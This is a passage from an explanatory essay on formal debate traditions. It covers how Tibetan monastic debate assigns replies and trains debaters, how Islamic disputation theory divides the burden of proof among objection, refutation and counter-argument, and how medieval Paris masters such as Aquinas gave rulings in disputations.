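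Sudo observes that over time Nyāya writers said little about what makes a good debater and much more about what makes a good judge. He says this is because hostile debate requires excellent judges. Vācaspati also gave debaters an honest reason to study tricks, since a judge may ask them what kind of trick their opponent has just used.

But judges like these would make the tricks nearly useless. Three impartial people who know both doctrines and remember every word would notice that "new" had turned into "nine". The teacher in Jayanta's hermitage can hope to get away with cheating because only his pupils are watching. So the tricks work best when the audience is least able to tell whether they protect a true belief or a false one.

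Impartial judges were hard to find because the debates were mostly about religion. Madhva, a thirteenth-century philosopher from a different Hindu school, wanted one judge or an odd number of them, free from passion and hatred and expert in every science. He also required them to be devoted to the god Viṣṇu, because he thought all virtuous people are. A Buddhist debating whether Viṣṇu exists would have had little reason to expect a fair hearing from such judges, though Varadarāja's rule would have allowed him to refuse them.

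## How does Tibetan monastic debate train its debaters?

Impartial judges were hard to find in India, and Tibetan monks usually debate without a judge. They debate in monastery courtyards, especially in the Geluk school, to which the Dalai Lamas belong. Georges Dreyfus describes these debates in *Tibetan Monastic Education* (2003), drawing on his years as a monk. He was the first Westerner to earn the Geluk school's highest degree.

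The defender (*damchawa*) sits on the ground, and the challenger (*riklampa*) stands over him. The challenger calls on Mañjuśrī, the Buddhist patron of wisdom, then asks the defender a question to get a thesis from him. At first the challenger speaks quietly and bends forward politely while the two agree on their terms. He also hides his plan, as Aristotle advised questioners to do. Once he thinks he has what he needs, he ties his robe around his waist and stands up straight. He ends each question with a loud clap and, as Perdue explains in *Tibetan Buddhist Debate*, stamps his left foot at the same moment.

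The defender has to answer fast. If he hesitates, the challenger claps three times and calls "chir, chir, chir", meaning "why?". Onlookers may join in, or ask the defender whether he is lost in meditation. Keeping up with the clapping leaves him little time to compose a speech, so he falls back on a few standard replies. *Inter-brain Synchronization in the Practice of Tibetan Monastic Debate* (van Vugt, Pollock and colleagues, 2020) cites the sociologist Kenneth Liberman, who traces this form of debate to Chapa Chökyi Senge, a twelfth-century Tibetan logician.

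### Four replies

Most of the challenger's questions are *consequences*, arguments that he builds from what the defender has said. They have the form "It follows that S is P, because it is M." The defender chooses from a short list of replies:

| Reply | What it commits the defender to | A consequence that deserves it |
|---|---|---|
| I accept. | S is P. | Sound is impermanent, because it is a product. |
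| The reason is not established. | S is not M. | Dogs are intelligent, because they are primates. |
| There is no pervasion. | Not every M is P. | Dogs are primates, because they are mammals. |
| Why? | He doubts that S is P and wants a reason. | Dogs are primates. (The challenger has given no reason yet.) |

If S is M and every M is P, then S must be P. So a defender who won't accept the conclusion has to say which premise he rejects. If he starts to explain what he means, the challenger tells him to give one of the replies. But the defender may also object that the question is faulty, which Euthydemus would never have allowed. Dreyfus's example is "Did you bring back the computer you stole?", which an innocent person can't answer yes or no.

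Ana needed the reply "There is no pervasion" in front of the village council. With it, she could have rejected Ben's unstated assumption that a cause of illness sickens everyone exposed to it, even without knowing about the boiled water.

According to *Who Deserves to Be Punished during a Formal Debate* (Jamtsho, 2026), the thirteenth-century scholar Sakya Paṇḍita, known as Sapaṇ, split the reply "no pervasion" in two. A defender had to say either that the reason leaves the conclusion uncertain or that it contradicts the conclusion. For example, being a mammal leaves it uncertain whether an animal is a primate, but rules out its being a reptile. Most monasteries kept the single reply, which is easier to defend because one exception justifies it.

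### Is every colour red?

Beginners spend about three years on textbooks called the *Collected Topics*, which start with colours. In one of the first exercises, the defender maintains that every colour is red, and the challenger offers the colour of a white conch shell as a counterexample.

1. **"It follows that the colour of a white conch is red, because it is a colour."** If the defender says there is no pervasion, he admits that not every colour is red, and he has lost. If he says the reason is not established, he is claiming that the colour of a white conch isn't a colour. The challenger answers that it is a colour, because it is white. So the defender says, "I accept."
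2. **"It follows that the colour of a white conch is not red, because it is white."** The defender can reject the reason only by saying that the colour of a white conch isn't white. He can reject the pervasion only by saying that one colour can be both white and red, and the challenger will answer that white and red exclude each other. If he accepts, he contradicts his previous answer, and the challenger shouts "Tsa!", meaning "finished".
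3. **"It follows that the colour of a white conch is red, because it is a colour."** The challenger has gone back to his first consequence. The defender can't accept it, because he has just agreed that the colour isn't red. He can't deny that it is a colour either. He has to say, "There is no pervasion," which means that not every colour is red. The challenger shouts "Tsa!" three times, because the original thesis is finished.

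The challenger has to say "the colour of a white conch", not just "a white conch". In *The Beginning Reasoning Methods*, a commentary on a beginners' chapter about colours, neoshakya explains that a vase isn't a colour, whatever colour it has. A conch isn't a colour either, so if the challenger had said only "a white conch", the defender could correctly have answered that the reason was not established.

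The conch refutes the thesis because nobody doubts that it is white. Dreyfus gives an example from more advanced study in which the premises are less certain. The defender says that things are impermanent because they are momentary, and that "momentary" means lasting only a brief moment. The challenger points to a mountain. If the defender agrees that it is older than a moment, the challenger argues that it must also last longer than a moment. The defender can try to distinguish the two. If that fails, he must either give up his explanation of "momentary" or deny the basic Buddhist teaching that things are momentary. The challenger may then jeer, "I thought you were a Buddhist!", and the defender may dare him to prove the teaching.

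Dreyfus calls the losing explanation a classical interpretation of Buddhist doctrine. So a good challenger can defeat a view that his own tradition respects, and the defender may lose only because he can't find the right distinction in time.

### One debater answers for everything

The defender has to put forward a true thesis and stay consistent, while the challenger asserts nothing. Perdue compares an ordinary proof to a promise, because the person stating it is trying to say something true, whereas a consequence only draws out what the defender's own statements imply. The challenger's questions must be relevant and follow from what came before, but he needn't believe them. In the first step above, he argues that the colour of a white conch is red, which neither monk believes.

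This resembles vitaṇḍā, in which one side only attacks, but Tibetan students learn both roles, and partners often swap before they finish. The challenger learns to break an argument into single steps and remember every answer, while the defender learns to see where a question is leading. However, a student who swaps roles doesn't have to defend the thesis he has just attacked, so swapping does less to expose one-sided arguments than the paired Greek games that Castelnérac and Marion describe.

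Debaters still use tricks despite the swap. Marieke van Vugt (2017) reports in *science at monastery gets real* that she learned many of them while translating debates with monks in India. For example, a debater who doesn't know the answer to a question may interpret it as a different question. In the same notes, she writes that a debater who doesn't know a subject in detail has "no place to hide". Both can be true, since a trick may get a monk past one question but probably not through hours of questioning.

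Early Tibetan theorists expected a debate to have an arbiter. According to Jamtsho, Tsurtön Shönu Sengge, one of Sapaṇ's teachers, listed sixteen ways to lose. Six applied to the defender, six to the challenger and three to the arbiter, who could be at fault for giving no ruling, a wrong ruling or one that didn't fit the stage of the debate. The sixteenth, not paying attention, applied to all three participants. Sapaṇ objected that an arbiter can't lose a debate, and he accepted only four faults, which he took from Dharmakīrti.

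Dreyfus thinks courtyard debates can do without an arbiter because anybody can spot a direct contradiction. The closed set of replies helps by turning a long argument into a series of short commitments. But many debates end without a direct contradiction, for example when the challenger runs out of questions or the defender says something that sounds ridiculous but might be right. Then there is no formal way to decide who won, and onlookers often disagree.

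### Becoming a geshe

A timetable from Sera, one of the three great Geluk monasteries, shows about eight hours of debate a day during debating sessions before 1959. Van Vugt and colleagues put the present average at about five hours a day, on at least 250 days a year. At that rate, a monk has debated for 16,250 to 20,000 hours after 13 to 16 years.

The training leads to the degree of *geshe*, short for a phrase meaning "spiritual friend". Students first memorise the main texts, then debate them with their classmates for years. Candidates for the highest rank, *lharampa*, must also sit as defender before their whole monastery. They face several hundred to several thousand challengers, any of whom may question them on any part of the curriculum, for up to ten hours. Nobody can fail this exam, but the crowd can humiliate a candidate who does badly.

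During Dreyfus's exam, his abbot joked that his answers were weak, and the assembly laughed. Dreyfus challenged them to justify their laughter, which made them laugh even more, and he counted the exchange as a win. His reply took composure, but it didn't show that his answers were strong.

Other stages have become stricter. In exile, students now take yearly tests that they can fail, and in 1995 the Geluk school introduced a seven-year series of written exams for lharampa candidates. Monks inside Tibet also take exams for the degree. In July 2026, 13 monks sat a preliminary exam at Drepung monastery in Lhasa, according to Xinhua's *Preliminary exam for highest Tibetan Buddhism degree held in Xizang* (2026).

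### What happens in the debaters' brains

Van Vugt and colleagues recorded electrical activity from both debaters' scalps while monks argued at Sera Jey, a monastery in southern India. Their first study compared about 13 beginners with about 13 experienced monks in 26 varied debates. The second compared about 50 beginners, who had already trained for 5.3 years on average, with about 50 experienced monks, who had trained for 16.1. Pairs in the second study first held a ten-minute debate to establish what their textbook said about compassion, then a fifteen-minute debate in which the challenger looked for inconsistencies. Nearly all pairs then swapped roles and repeated both debates.

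In both studies, a slow brain rhythm that scientists often associate with absorption grew stronger as the debates went on. It tended to grow more in experienced monks, though in the second study this difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the electrode the researchers had chosen in advance. Another rhythm was more closely synchronised between the two debaters when they agreed than when they disagreed, though the evidence for this was weak in the first study and much stronger in the second.

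These rhythms are hard to interpret. The slow one could reflect effort instead of absorption, and experienced debaters have also spent more years living as monks. Agreement was also hard to identify. Only about 20% of the moments the original observer marked as agreement or disagreement fell within periods that all the later raters had identified.

Debate may also help people handle their emotions. *Effect of Contemplative Monastic Debate Practice on Emotion Regulation and Experience* compares a control group with novices, none of them monks, who attended a month-long debate retreat. The novices reported less difficulty regulating their emotions, but the groups didn't differ in how positive or negative their emotions were. Van Vugt and Mishra, in *Transformative Power of Monastic Debate and Analytical Meditation*, did find more positive and less negative emotion after a month of training.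 But they had no suitable control group for that comparison, so something other than debate may explain the change.

None of these studies tested whether debate makes people better at reasoning or leaves them with truer beliefs.

### Cleverness or understanding?

Critics can say that this training makes monks clever at defending doctrines they were always going to accept. The Dalai Lama raised part of this worry when he addressed monks after a debate. *Attending a Presentation of Debate at Tashi Lhunpo Monastery*, from the Bureau of His Holiness the Dalai Lama, reports that he repeated a saying that debaters are really proficient once they can get an opponent to accept something untrue. He added that this might be only an intellectual accomplishment, and that the real point was to transform the mind.

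The curriculum limits what debate can discover. *Debate Manuals (Yig cha) in dGe lugs Monastic Colleges* notes that each Geluk college has its own debate manuals. Dreyfus says that monks freely question the manuals but tend to return to them despite their doubts. On some subjects, they don't expect reason to settle anything. They think only a Buddha can know which actions lead to a bad rebirth, so they debate monastic discipline mainly to learn the texts. A mistake in a manual could survive thousands of debates between monks who all learned from it, just as a premise shared by all of Socrates's partners could mislead them all.

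Monks can't win just by appealing to a teacher. Students in the same class have different teachers, and a debater who says "my teacher said so" seems unable to think for himself. He may quote an authoritative text, but the defender can often reinterpret it. Scholars who see debate as a form of inquiry think quoting a text shows that a debater's position is weak. Others think debate exists to help students absorb the great texts, so quoting them is fine.

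Defenders of the system reply that it is meant to produce understanding, not new doctrine. Ngawang Sonam counts taming one's own mind among the ultimate goals of traditional Tibetan education. This is a good defence of debate as a teaching method, since a monk who has answered every objection his classmates could think of probably understands a doctrine better than one who has only memorised it. However, he could gain the same understanding of a false doctrine. Samdhong Rinpoche (2014), in *Tibetan Debate, a Dialectic Process of Disputation*, goes further, claiming that the Buddha encouraged debate as a way to discover the truth. Debate can do that only if debaters are willing to give up a doctrine when they lose and don't take all their premises from the same books.

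In twelve years of practice, Dreyfus rarely saw people use debate to wound or humiliate each other. Teachers told students to treat it as an exercise and be open to being wrong. Dreyfus thinks most debates reflected an honest interest in ideas, though he loved debating as a student and may judge it kindly.

More of the debaters are now nuns. In 2012 the Dalai Lama's initiative led to a programme that lets nuns earn the *geshema* degree, the women's form of geshe, and the first 20 graduated in 2016. Another 33, from five nunneries in India and Nepal, earned it in 2026, according to Tibetan Review's *33 more earn Tibetan Buddhists’ top Gelug school degree for nuns* (2026). A record 173 nuns sat exams that year, according to Lewis's *33 New Geshemas Graduate in 2026*. The exams run over four years, so many of the others were still partway through.

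Monks and nuns are also learning science. In 2022 three monks, a nun and a lay science teacher spent three months training in neuroscience at Northwestern University in the United States. They helped design a study of lucid dreaming, recorded participants' brain activity overnight and became co-authors of *Inducing Lucid Dreaming Based on a Contemplative Practice of Compassion*. Studies like this could give debaters premises that don't come from their manuals.

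## How did Islamic disputation theory divide the burden of proof?

In Tibetan courtyard debate, the challenger can win without proving anything. In Islamic disputation theory, what the challenger must prove depends on which of three attacks he chooses. If he only doubts a premise, he doesn't have to prove anything. If he says that the whole argument fails, he must show why. If he argues that the thesis is false, he becomes a defender and must prove a thesis of his own.

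### From legal debate to a general theory

Muslim theologians and jurists called their art of debate *jadal*, or dialectic. A book by Youcef Soufi, described on Legal History Blog (2023), traces how jurists in Iraq and Persia formalised their debate gatherings in the early tenth century. *The Art of Debate in Islam* (Arif, 2020) cites the historian George Makdisi's view that scholars became pre-eminent in a field by disputing.

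Around 1300, Shams al-Dīn al-Samarqandī turned this practice into a general theory called *ādāb al-baḥth*, "the rules of inquiry". According to *Ādābu’l-Baḥs̱ Devrimine Doğru Son Evrim* (Pehlivan and Ceylan, 2015), he built on a manual of legal dispute by his teacher, Burhān al-Dīn al-Nasafī. Seventeen of the manual's twenty chapters deal with kinds of evidence peculiar to Islamic law. Samarqandī's treatise defines the terms of debate, explains the procedure, and applies it to one problem each from theology, philosophy and law.

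Historians agree that Samarqandī drew on al-Nasafī, but they give legal practice different weight. Miller, in *Islamic Disputation Theory*, which began as a dissertation in 1984, follows dialectic through theology, philosophy and law, and asks how much of it goes back to Aristotle. El-Rouayheb (2013), in *‘The Rules of Inquiry’ and the ideal of verification*, names both Aristotle and the older legal and theological dialectic as influences. Walter Edward Young puts the most weight on law. In his foreword to Miller's book, he traces Samarqandī's method through three earlier writers on legal dispute. In his dissertation, *The dialectical forge* (2012), he also describes debate as the main force that formed Islamic law.

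The vocabulary supports Young's view. Al-Nasafī's manual already defines counter-argument and "usurpation", both of which the later division of the burden of proof depends on. The later word for the defender also comes from legal debate, where it meant someone who gives the reason for a ruling. But the legal vocabulary doesn't rule out Aristotle's influence, since scholars had begun translating his *Topics* into Arabic about five centuries before Samarqandī.

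Religious colleges taught Samarqandī's treatise until the twentieth century, and Young counts more than 50 commentaries and glosses on it. In the sixteenth century the Ottoman judge and professor Taşköprüzade wrote an easier handbook, which Arif translates. El-Rouayheb finds that interest in the theory rose dramatically in the Ottoman Empire in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and thinks Ottoman scholars noticeably developed it. Miller thought later writers hardly went beyond Samarqandī's rules, a claim that *Post-Samarqandi Ottoman Argumentation Theory* disputes.

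### Three ways to attack

Taşköprüzade calls the defender the *claimant* (*muʿallil*) and the challenger the *questioner* (*sāʾil*). Once the defender has given an argument for his thesis, the challenger can attack a premise, the argument as a whole, or the thesis itself:

| Move | What the challenger does | What the challenger must prove | What the defender does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection (*munāqaḍa*) | asks for proof of a premise | nothing | proves the premise, points out that it is evident or already granted, or proves the thesis in another way |
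| Refutation (*naqḍ*) | says that the argument as a whole fails, for example because it is circular or would also prove something false | that the argument has this fault | contests the charge, or proves the thesis in another way |
| Counter-argument (*muʿāraḍa*) | argues for the opposite of the thesis | the opposite of the thesis | becomes the challenger, and may use any of the three moves |

A challenger who rejects a whole argument without giving a reason is guilty of *mukābara*, which Arif translates as arrogance or obstinacy.

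When a challenger objects to a premise, he may add a reason for his doubt. Suppose Ana blames the fever on the well because its water is foul. Ben asks her to prove that it's foul, since fallen leaves might have turned it brown. Even if Ana shows that there are no leaves in the well, she still has to prove that the water is foul, because mud or rust could have coloured it. If foulness, leaves, mud and rust were equally likely at first, ruling out leaves raises the chance of foulness only from 25% to 33%. Taşköprüzade therefore lets a defender attack the reason for a doubt, instead of proving the premise, only if no other reason for the doubt is possible.

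Someone who merely reports another person's thesis has a much lighter burden of proof, because the challenger can ask him only to show that the report is accurate. In Aristotle's account, an answerer who took up Heraclitus's view had to defend it as Heraclitus would have.

### Is the world eternal?

Arif gives an example from Saçaklızade, an Ottoman scholar who died in the 1730s. A philosopher defends the thesis that the world is eternal:

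1. Everything that is an effect of an eternal being is eternal.
2. The world is an effect of an eternal being.
3. So the world is eternal.

The challenger replies that the same reasoning would make daily events eternal, since they are also effects of an eternal being. But this morning's rain obviously isn't eternal. Neither side disputes that daily events are effects of an eternal being, so the first premise must be false.

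By Taşköprüzade's definitions this is a refutation, because it shows that the argument proves too much. It doesn't show that the world had a beginning. The world could be eternal for some other reason, and a refutation leaves the defender free to look for a better argument. Oruç, Üzelgün and Sadek (2023) point out in *Sequencing Critical Moves for Ethical Argumentation Practice* that Samarqandī himself drew this limit.

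The philosopher could also accept that daily events are eternal, but nobody would believe him. His best reply is probably to contest the comparison by saying that an eternal being produces the world directly, but produces daily events only through a chain of changing causes. His first premise would then cover only direct effects. The challenger would have to find another fault, or ask him to prove that the world is a direct effect.

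Saçaklızade's example stops at the refutation, but we can imagine the other two moves. To make an objection, the challenger would ask why every effect of an eternal being must be eternal. He might add that such a being could choose to make something later. The philosopher would then have to prove his first premise.

To make a counter-argument, the challenger would leave the philosopher's argument alone and offer his own:

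1. Whatever changes had a beginning.
2. The world changes.
3. So the world had a beginning.

The two have now swapped roles, so the philosopher can ask for proof that everything that changes had a beginning, and the original challenger has to give it. This makes a counter-argument risky, because the challenger takes on a burden of proof without answering the other side's argument. If nobody finds a fault in either argument, the listeners know that at least one is unsound but not which, and an elenchus leaves them with much the same problem.

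### Usurpation

Suppose the challenger argues that the philosopher's first premise is false without first asking him to prove it. His reason is that an eternal being acts by choice, and whoever acts by choice can wait. This is *usurpation* (*ghaṣb*), because the challenger has taken over the task of proof before the defender has had a chance to prove the premise. Taşköprüzade lets the challenger argue against the premise only after the defender has offered a proof of it.

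A permitted reason for doubt differs only slightly from usurpation. The challenger may ask for proof of the premise because an eternal being *might* choose to act later, but he may not yet argue that the premise is false because such a being *does* choose to.

Taşköprüzade justifies the rule on the grounds that usurpation leads to disorder. Young gives a better reason in a passage that Ibn Haldun University quotes: a counter-argument that comes too early keeps the defender from stating all the support for his thesis and having it tested. Young adds that manuals of legal theory and dialectic already required a strict order of objections, and that most of them put the counter-argument last.

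The rule can protect the challenger too. If he tries to prove a premise false and fails, listeners may conclude that it's true, although nobody has given a reason to believe it. When Alfred asked for proof that Bob *hadn't* stolen the rake, he wanted Dana to make this mistake.

But under this rule, the audience may learn only that a premise is unproved, even when the challenger could have shown that it is false. If the defender can't prove it, his argument fails, and the challenger may never get to disprove the premise. The challenger can partly make up for this by mentioning his evidence as a reason for doubt, but he doesn't have to.

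Oruç and his co-authors list three other faults that scholars of disputation named after flaws of character. A debater is arrogant if he doubts an indisputable premise without giving a reason, and he "subjugates" the other side if he insists on a claim without supporting it. He is hasty if he argues against the thesis from the start. A listener can detect all three from what a debater says and when he says it, without knowing his motives.

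### Why a debate has to end

Taşköprüzade says that a debate must end in one of two ways, because neither person can go on for ever. In *ifḥām*, or silencing, the defender runs out of arguments for his thesis. In *ilzām*, or compelled acceptance, the defender's argument reaches a premise that is necessarily true or already accepted, and the challenger has nothing left to attack.

Each time the challenger objects, the defender must prove another premise. He can't do this endlessly, and he can't argue in a circle, because the challenger would refute him by pointing out the circularity. So he must either stop without a proof or reach a premise that needs none. The debate can't end in a draw, because a defender who hasn't proved his thesis has failed to meet his burden of proof.

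This shows that a debate must end, but not that the right side wins. A defender whose thesis is true can run out of arguments, as the teacher in Jayanta's hermitage did. A challenger can lose by accepting a false premise. When the two disagree about whether a premise is self-evident, the rule gives them no way to decide who is right.

Taşköprüzade's handbook closes with nine rules of conduct. Debaters shouldn't laugh, shout, wander off the subject or treat an opponent with contempt. They shouldn't attack an argument before they understand it, and they may ask to hear it again. They may also ask what an unclear term means, whereas Euthydemus never wanted Cleinias to ask this. They also shouldn't debate people of high rank, presumably because it's hard to press an objection against someone who inspires awe.

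### Al-Ghazzali's conditions for honest debate

Two centuries before Samarqandī, the theologian and jurist al-Ghazzali (died 1111), who had written about dialectic himself, doubted that most debaters wanted the truth. In *The Book of Knowledge*, the opening book of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, he blames their patrons. Scholars studied law to win posts when rulers needed legal advice, then took up theology when rulers enjoyed theological arguments. When theological disputes threatened to cause bloodshed, they returned to law and argued mainly about the differences between two schools of law. He thinks that if rulers had favoured another subject, the scholars would have taken it up, still insisting that they only wanted to serve God.

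Debaters compared themselves to the Companions of the Prophet Muhammad, who had consulted one another on hard cases. Al-Ghazzali replies with eight conditions that honest debate has to meet:

1. The debater has already fulfilled his personal religious duties.
2. No more urgent duty to the community needs his attention.
3. He can form his own legal opinion and isn't bound to a school.
4. The question concerns a case that has happened or is likely to happen.
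5. The debate takes place in private, not before rulers and celebrities.
6. He looks for the truth as he would for a lost object, and doesn't mind who finds it.
7. He lets his opponent drop one argument for another.
8. He debates people from whom he expects to learn.

The third condition excludes any jurist who must follow his school, because he can't change his mind, however good the other side's argument is. He can only say that the founder of his school might have had an answer. Al-Ghazzali thinks none of his contemporaries could judge independently, so by his own standard their legal debates couldn't be honest. The condition seems too strict, because a jurist who can't change his own ruling may still show listeners where another ruling is weak.

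For the sixth condition, al-Ghazzali tells of a woman who corrected the caliph ʿUmar while he was addressing an assembly. He admitted in front of everyone that she was right and he was wrong. The later theorists shared this ideal. Oruç and his co-authors quote the Ottoman logician Gelenbevī, who wrote that it doesn't matter "through whose voice truth manifests".

The seventh condition bears most directly on the burden of proof. Al-Ghazzali describes a debater who explains a legal rule and invites his critic to offer a better explanation. The critic says he knows of others but is "under no obligation" to mention them. Al-Ghazzali answers that if the critic doesn't know any, he is lying, and if he does, he is sinfully hiding knowledge from someone who asked for it. Ben did something similar when he kept quiet about the boiled water.

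Taşköprüzade's rules meet only half of this condition. They let a defender switch to a new argument, though Gautama had counted changing one's reason as a point of defeat. But they also let a challenger object to a premise without saying why. This is fair when he doesn't know whether the premise is true, but it also lets him withhold anything relevant that he does know.

Al-Ghazzali also lists ten vices that come from debating for victory: envy, pride, rancour, backbiting, self-praise, prying, pleasure in others' misfortunes, deception, resistance to the truth, and hypocrisy. He says debaters fight over who sits nearest the centre of the hall. When a rival comes to town, they ask about his early life and his skin diseases so that they can embarrass him if they need to. They come to hate it when an opponent is right, and they object out of habit to whatever they hear.

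Al-Ghazzali considers the reply that rivalry at least keeps scholarship alive. He agrees that it does, just as the promise of ball games gets boys to go to school. A scholar who argues out of ambition may even save other people while ruining himself, like a candle that gives light as it burns up. But if he also encourages them to love wealth and power, he ruins them too, like a fire that consumes itself and everything around it.

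## What did the master's ruling add to medieval disputation?

Under Taşköprüzade's rules, a debate ended when one of the two debaters had nothing left to say. In the universities of medieval Europe, the debaters could stop without settling the question. On a later day a master, or teacher, gave a ruling called the *determination*, in which he answered the question himself, explained his reasons, and replied to the arguments against his answer.

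### Authorities who disagree

Medieval Christians deferred to the Church Fathers, the great theologians of the early Church, but the Fathers often contradicted each other. In the early twelfth century, the logician Peter Abelard collected their conflicting statements on 158 questions in a book called *Sic et non* ("Yes and No").

Abelard says in the *Prologue to Sic et Non* that many of these contradictions may be only apparent. A scribe may have miscopied the text. For example, the Gospels disagree about whether the crucifixion took place at the third hour or the sixth, and Abelard cites the Church Father Jerome, who blamed scribes for confusing two similar Greek numerals. A forger may have used a saint's name, or the author may have later changed his mind or only reported someone else's opinion. Two authors may also use the same word in different senses, and Abelard thinks that noticing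 this resolves many disputes easily. If a contradiction remains, he says, the reader should follow the authority with the stronger support.

Abelard wrote that "through doubting we come to questioning and through questions we perceive the truth". But he left all 158 questions open, so his readers learned how to look for an answer without seeing anyone reach one. A generation later, Peter Lombard made a similar collection, the *Sentences*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Literary Forms of Medieval Philosophy*, he gave his own answers, though he openly left some questions for others to answer.

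Public disputation developed from lectures, as Noone explains in *Scholasticism*. Masters lecturing on the Bible would stop to discuss a short question about the text. The questions grew too complicated for the end of a class, so in the second half of the twelfth century schools began to hold separate sessions for them. At the University of Paris, the statutes of 1215 regulated the days and times for disputing. By then disputation was becoming part of a master's job. Theology masters had to hold public disputations, which took place at least once every two weeks.

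### Two sessions

An ordinary disputation went roughly like this:

1. The master chose a question and announced it in advance.
2. At the first session, an advanced student called the *respondent* defended an answer. Another student, the *opponent*, argued against it, and others in the room could object too.
3. The respondent replied to the objections and offered a provisional solution.
4. At a second session, at least a day later, the master gave his determination and answered each objection to the position he had taken.

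The respondent defended a position, the opponent challenged it and the master judged the debate. But the master wasn't neutral, because the respondent was often defending the master's own view.

Much more rarely, perhaps once a year or less, a master held a *quodlibetal* disputation (from the Latin for "about anything"), in which the audience chose the questions. Moonan, in *Aquinas's Quodlibet XII, qu. 14*, describes these as grand occasions, with guests from outside the university and sometimes an allowance of the faculty's best wine. No master had to hold one, and only experienced masters were likely to risk it.

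Not all the questions were serious. Somebody asked the theologian Thomas Aquinas whether truth is stronger than wine, a king or a woman, a question he called suitable for the young. He replied that the four have nothing in common except that each can change a human heart. Wine changes the body, a woman stirs desire, a king governs what people do, and truth moves the intellect. Aquinas ranked the intellect highest, so he judged truth the strongest.

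### Can a thing be false?

Aquinas held the disputations on which he based his book *On Truth* at Paris in the late 1250s. The tenth article of Question One asks whether a thing can be false, as when people speak of false gold.

He begins with six arguments that nothing is false. According to one of them, truth is agreement between a thing and a mind. God knows each thing exactly as it is, so everything agrees with God's mind, and nothing is false.

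Four arguments follow on the other side. One starts from Augustine, another Church Father, who defined the false as whatever resembles something without being it. Every creature resembles God without being God, so every creature is false.

Aquinas rules that nothing is false in itself, though some things are false in relation to us. He accepts that truth is agreement between a thing and a mind, but distinguishes God's mind from human minds. Nothing is false in relation to God's mind. Human beings, however, learn what things are from how they look, and some things look like what they are not. False gold, for example, has the colour of gold without its nature, which makes a mistake likely but doesn't force anyone to make one.

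Each side was therefore partly right, and Aquinas replies to all ten arguments. These are his answers to the first six:

| Argument that nothing is false | Aquinas's reply |
|---|---|
| The true is what is. So the false is what is not, and that isn't a thing. | "What is" can also mean "what is as people say it is". A thing can exist without being what people say it is. |
| The true can't be one kind of being and the false another, because everything that exists is true. | Strictly speaking, "true" doesn't pick out a kind of being. It only adds something that the word "being" leaves unsaid. |
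| Everything agrees with God's mind. | This is correct, as far as God's mind is concerned. |
| A thing is true because it has a form, the nature that makes it what it is, and everything has some form. | Everything has some form, but not always the one that its appearance suggests. |
| Evil exists only in good things, so falsity could exist only in true things. The same thing would then be both true and false. | It can be both in different respects. A painted horse is a false horse only because it is a true picture. |
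| Unlikeness can't make a thing false, because everything is unlike something. Likeness can't either, because likeness makes things true. | Both are needed. The likeness misleads people, and the unlikeness makes them wrong. |

He answers the argument that every creature is false by saying that only a close resemblance deceives people, and that someone would have to be very stupid to mistake a creature for God.

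Aquinas usually finds a sense in which an objection is true and then shows that it doesn't count against the ruling. He rarely tells an objector that he is simply wrong. Socrates similarly helped Cleinias by separating the two meanings of "learn". This is generous, but a clever master could protect a bad ruling by inventing a new distinction for every objection. Much of the argument in this article relies on the distinction between God's mind and ours, which Aquinas introduces before he replies to anybody. He is less convincing when someone argues that things can be false even though everything that exists is true, just as things can be evil even though everything that exists is good. He answers with a new distinction between having a nature, which makes a thing true, and fulfilling its purpose, which makes it good, but somebody who doubts the ruling has little reason to accept that.

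### Why the second day mattered

The teacher in Jayanta's hermitage cheated because he couldn't remember a proof while his pupils were watching, whereas a Paris master could have gone home and looked for it. *The Medieval Culture of Disputation* (Novikoff, 2013) retells a fourteenth-century story in which the devil, disguised as a student, defeats the theologian Albert the Great with three arguments that Albert can't understand. Albert paces his cell that night until a voice tells him how to answer, and he wins the next day. The story is fiction, but a preacher could tell it because people knew a master might lose one day and still be right.

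In an ordinary disputation, the respondent faced the objections first, which spared the master from losing in person. But the master's task was harder in another way, because he had to answer every objection in public and under his own name.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters that the master answers every objection. Suppose that a ruling has a 50% chance of being right and faces five objections. The master has a 90% chance of finding a good answer to any one objection if he is right, and a 60% chance if he is wrong. If he may choose a single objection to answer, he will nearly always find one he can handle, so listeners learn almost nothing from his success. But he can answer all five about 59% of the time if he is right and only 8% of the time if he is wrong. Listeners who hear five good answers should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that he is right from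 50% to about 88%.

This assumes that finding one good answer doesn't make the next one easier, and that listeners can recognise a good answer. The second assumption was more realistic at Paris than in Jayanta's hermitage, because other masters attended public disputations. They could also take up the same question later and rule the other way, which was an important check on a judge who had a stake in the result.

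### What the texts preserve

The written versions keep a few traces of the live exchange. The first article of *On Truth* is about whether "true" and "being" mean the same thing. The Latin text, which the Lyceum Institute (2024) prints beside a translation, includes the words *Respondens dicebat*, "the respondent said". The respondent had answered that the two are the same in reality but differ in concept, and somebody then attacked this answer. Aquinas's ruling is close to the respondent's answer, so a student who struggled on the first day could turn out to be right on the second.

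In the eleventh article, on whether the senses can be false, somebody answers that sight is never wrong about colour. An objector replies that a white object looks green through green glass. Aquinas rules that the senses judge colours correctly unless the eye is faulty or something gets in the way. The exception covers the green glass, though he may have thought of the exception before anybody objected.

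These texts aren't transcripts. According to Noone, Aquinas reworked his disputed questions on the soul for publication, while other masters' disputations survive as reports that nobody revised. A master who edited his own text could improve his replies, and perhaps leave out an objection that had embarrassed him. Aquinas's most famous book, the *Summa Theologiae*, is even further from live debate. He wrote its articles, including the objections, at his desk in the form of short disputations.

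### Answers fixed in advance

A master could also support a ruling by quoting authorities. Aquinas discussed whether he should in a quodlibetal question, translated in McPike (2019), *Aquinas on the use of reason vs. authority*, and answered that it depends on the purpose. To remove a doubt about whether something is so, a master should quote authorities that the other side accepts, such as the Old Testament in a debate with Jews. But if he wants students to understand why it is so, he has to give reasons. Otherwise they will be certain of the answer without understanding it.

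The Church had already decided the answers to some questions. In 1270 the bishop of Paris condemned thirteen propositions, including the claim that the world is eternal, and in 1277 he condemned 219. Mirianashvili notes that such condemnations were directed at ideas rather than named individuals, and that their target was the arts faculty, where masters taught Aristotle's philosophy.

The arts masters had also forbidden themselves, in a statute of 1272, to dispute purely theological questions such as the Trinity (translated in UC Davis' *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241*). If a question touched both faith and philosophy, a master who ruled against the faith had three days to retract the ruling, or the faculty would expel him as a heretic. Any master who came across an argument that seemed to undermine the faith had to refute it, declare it false or skip it.

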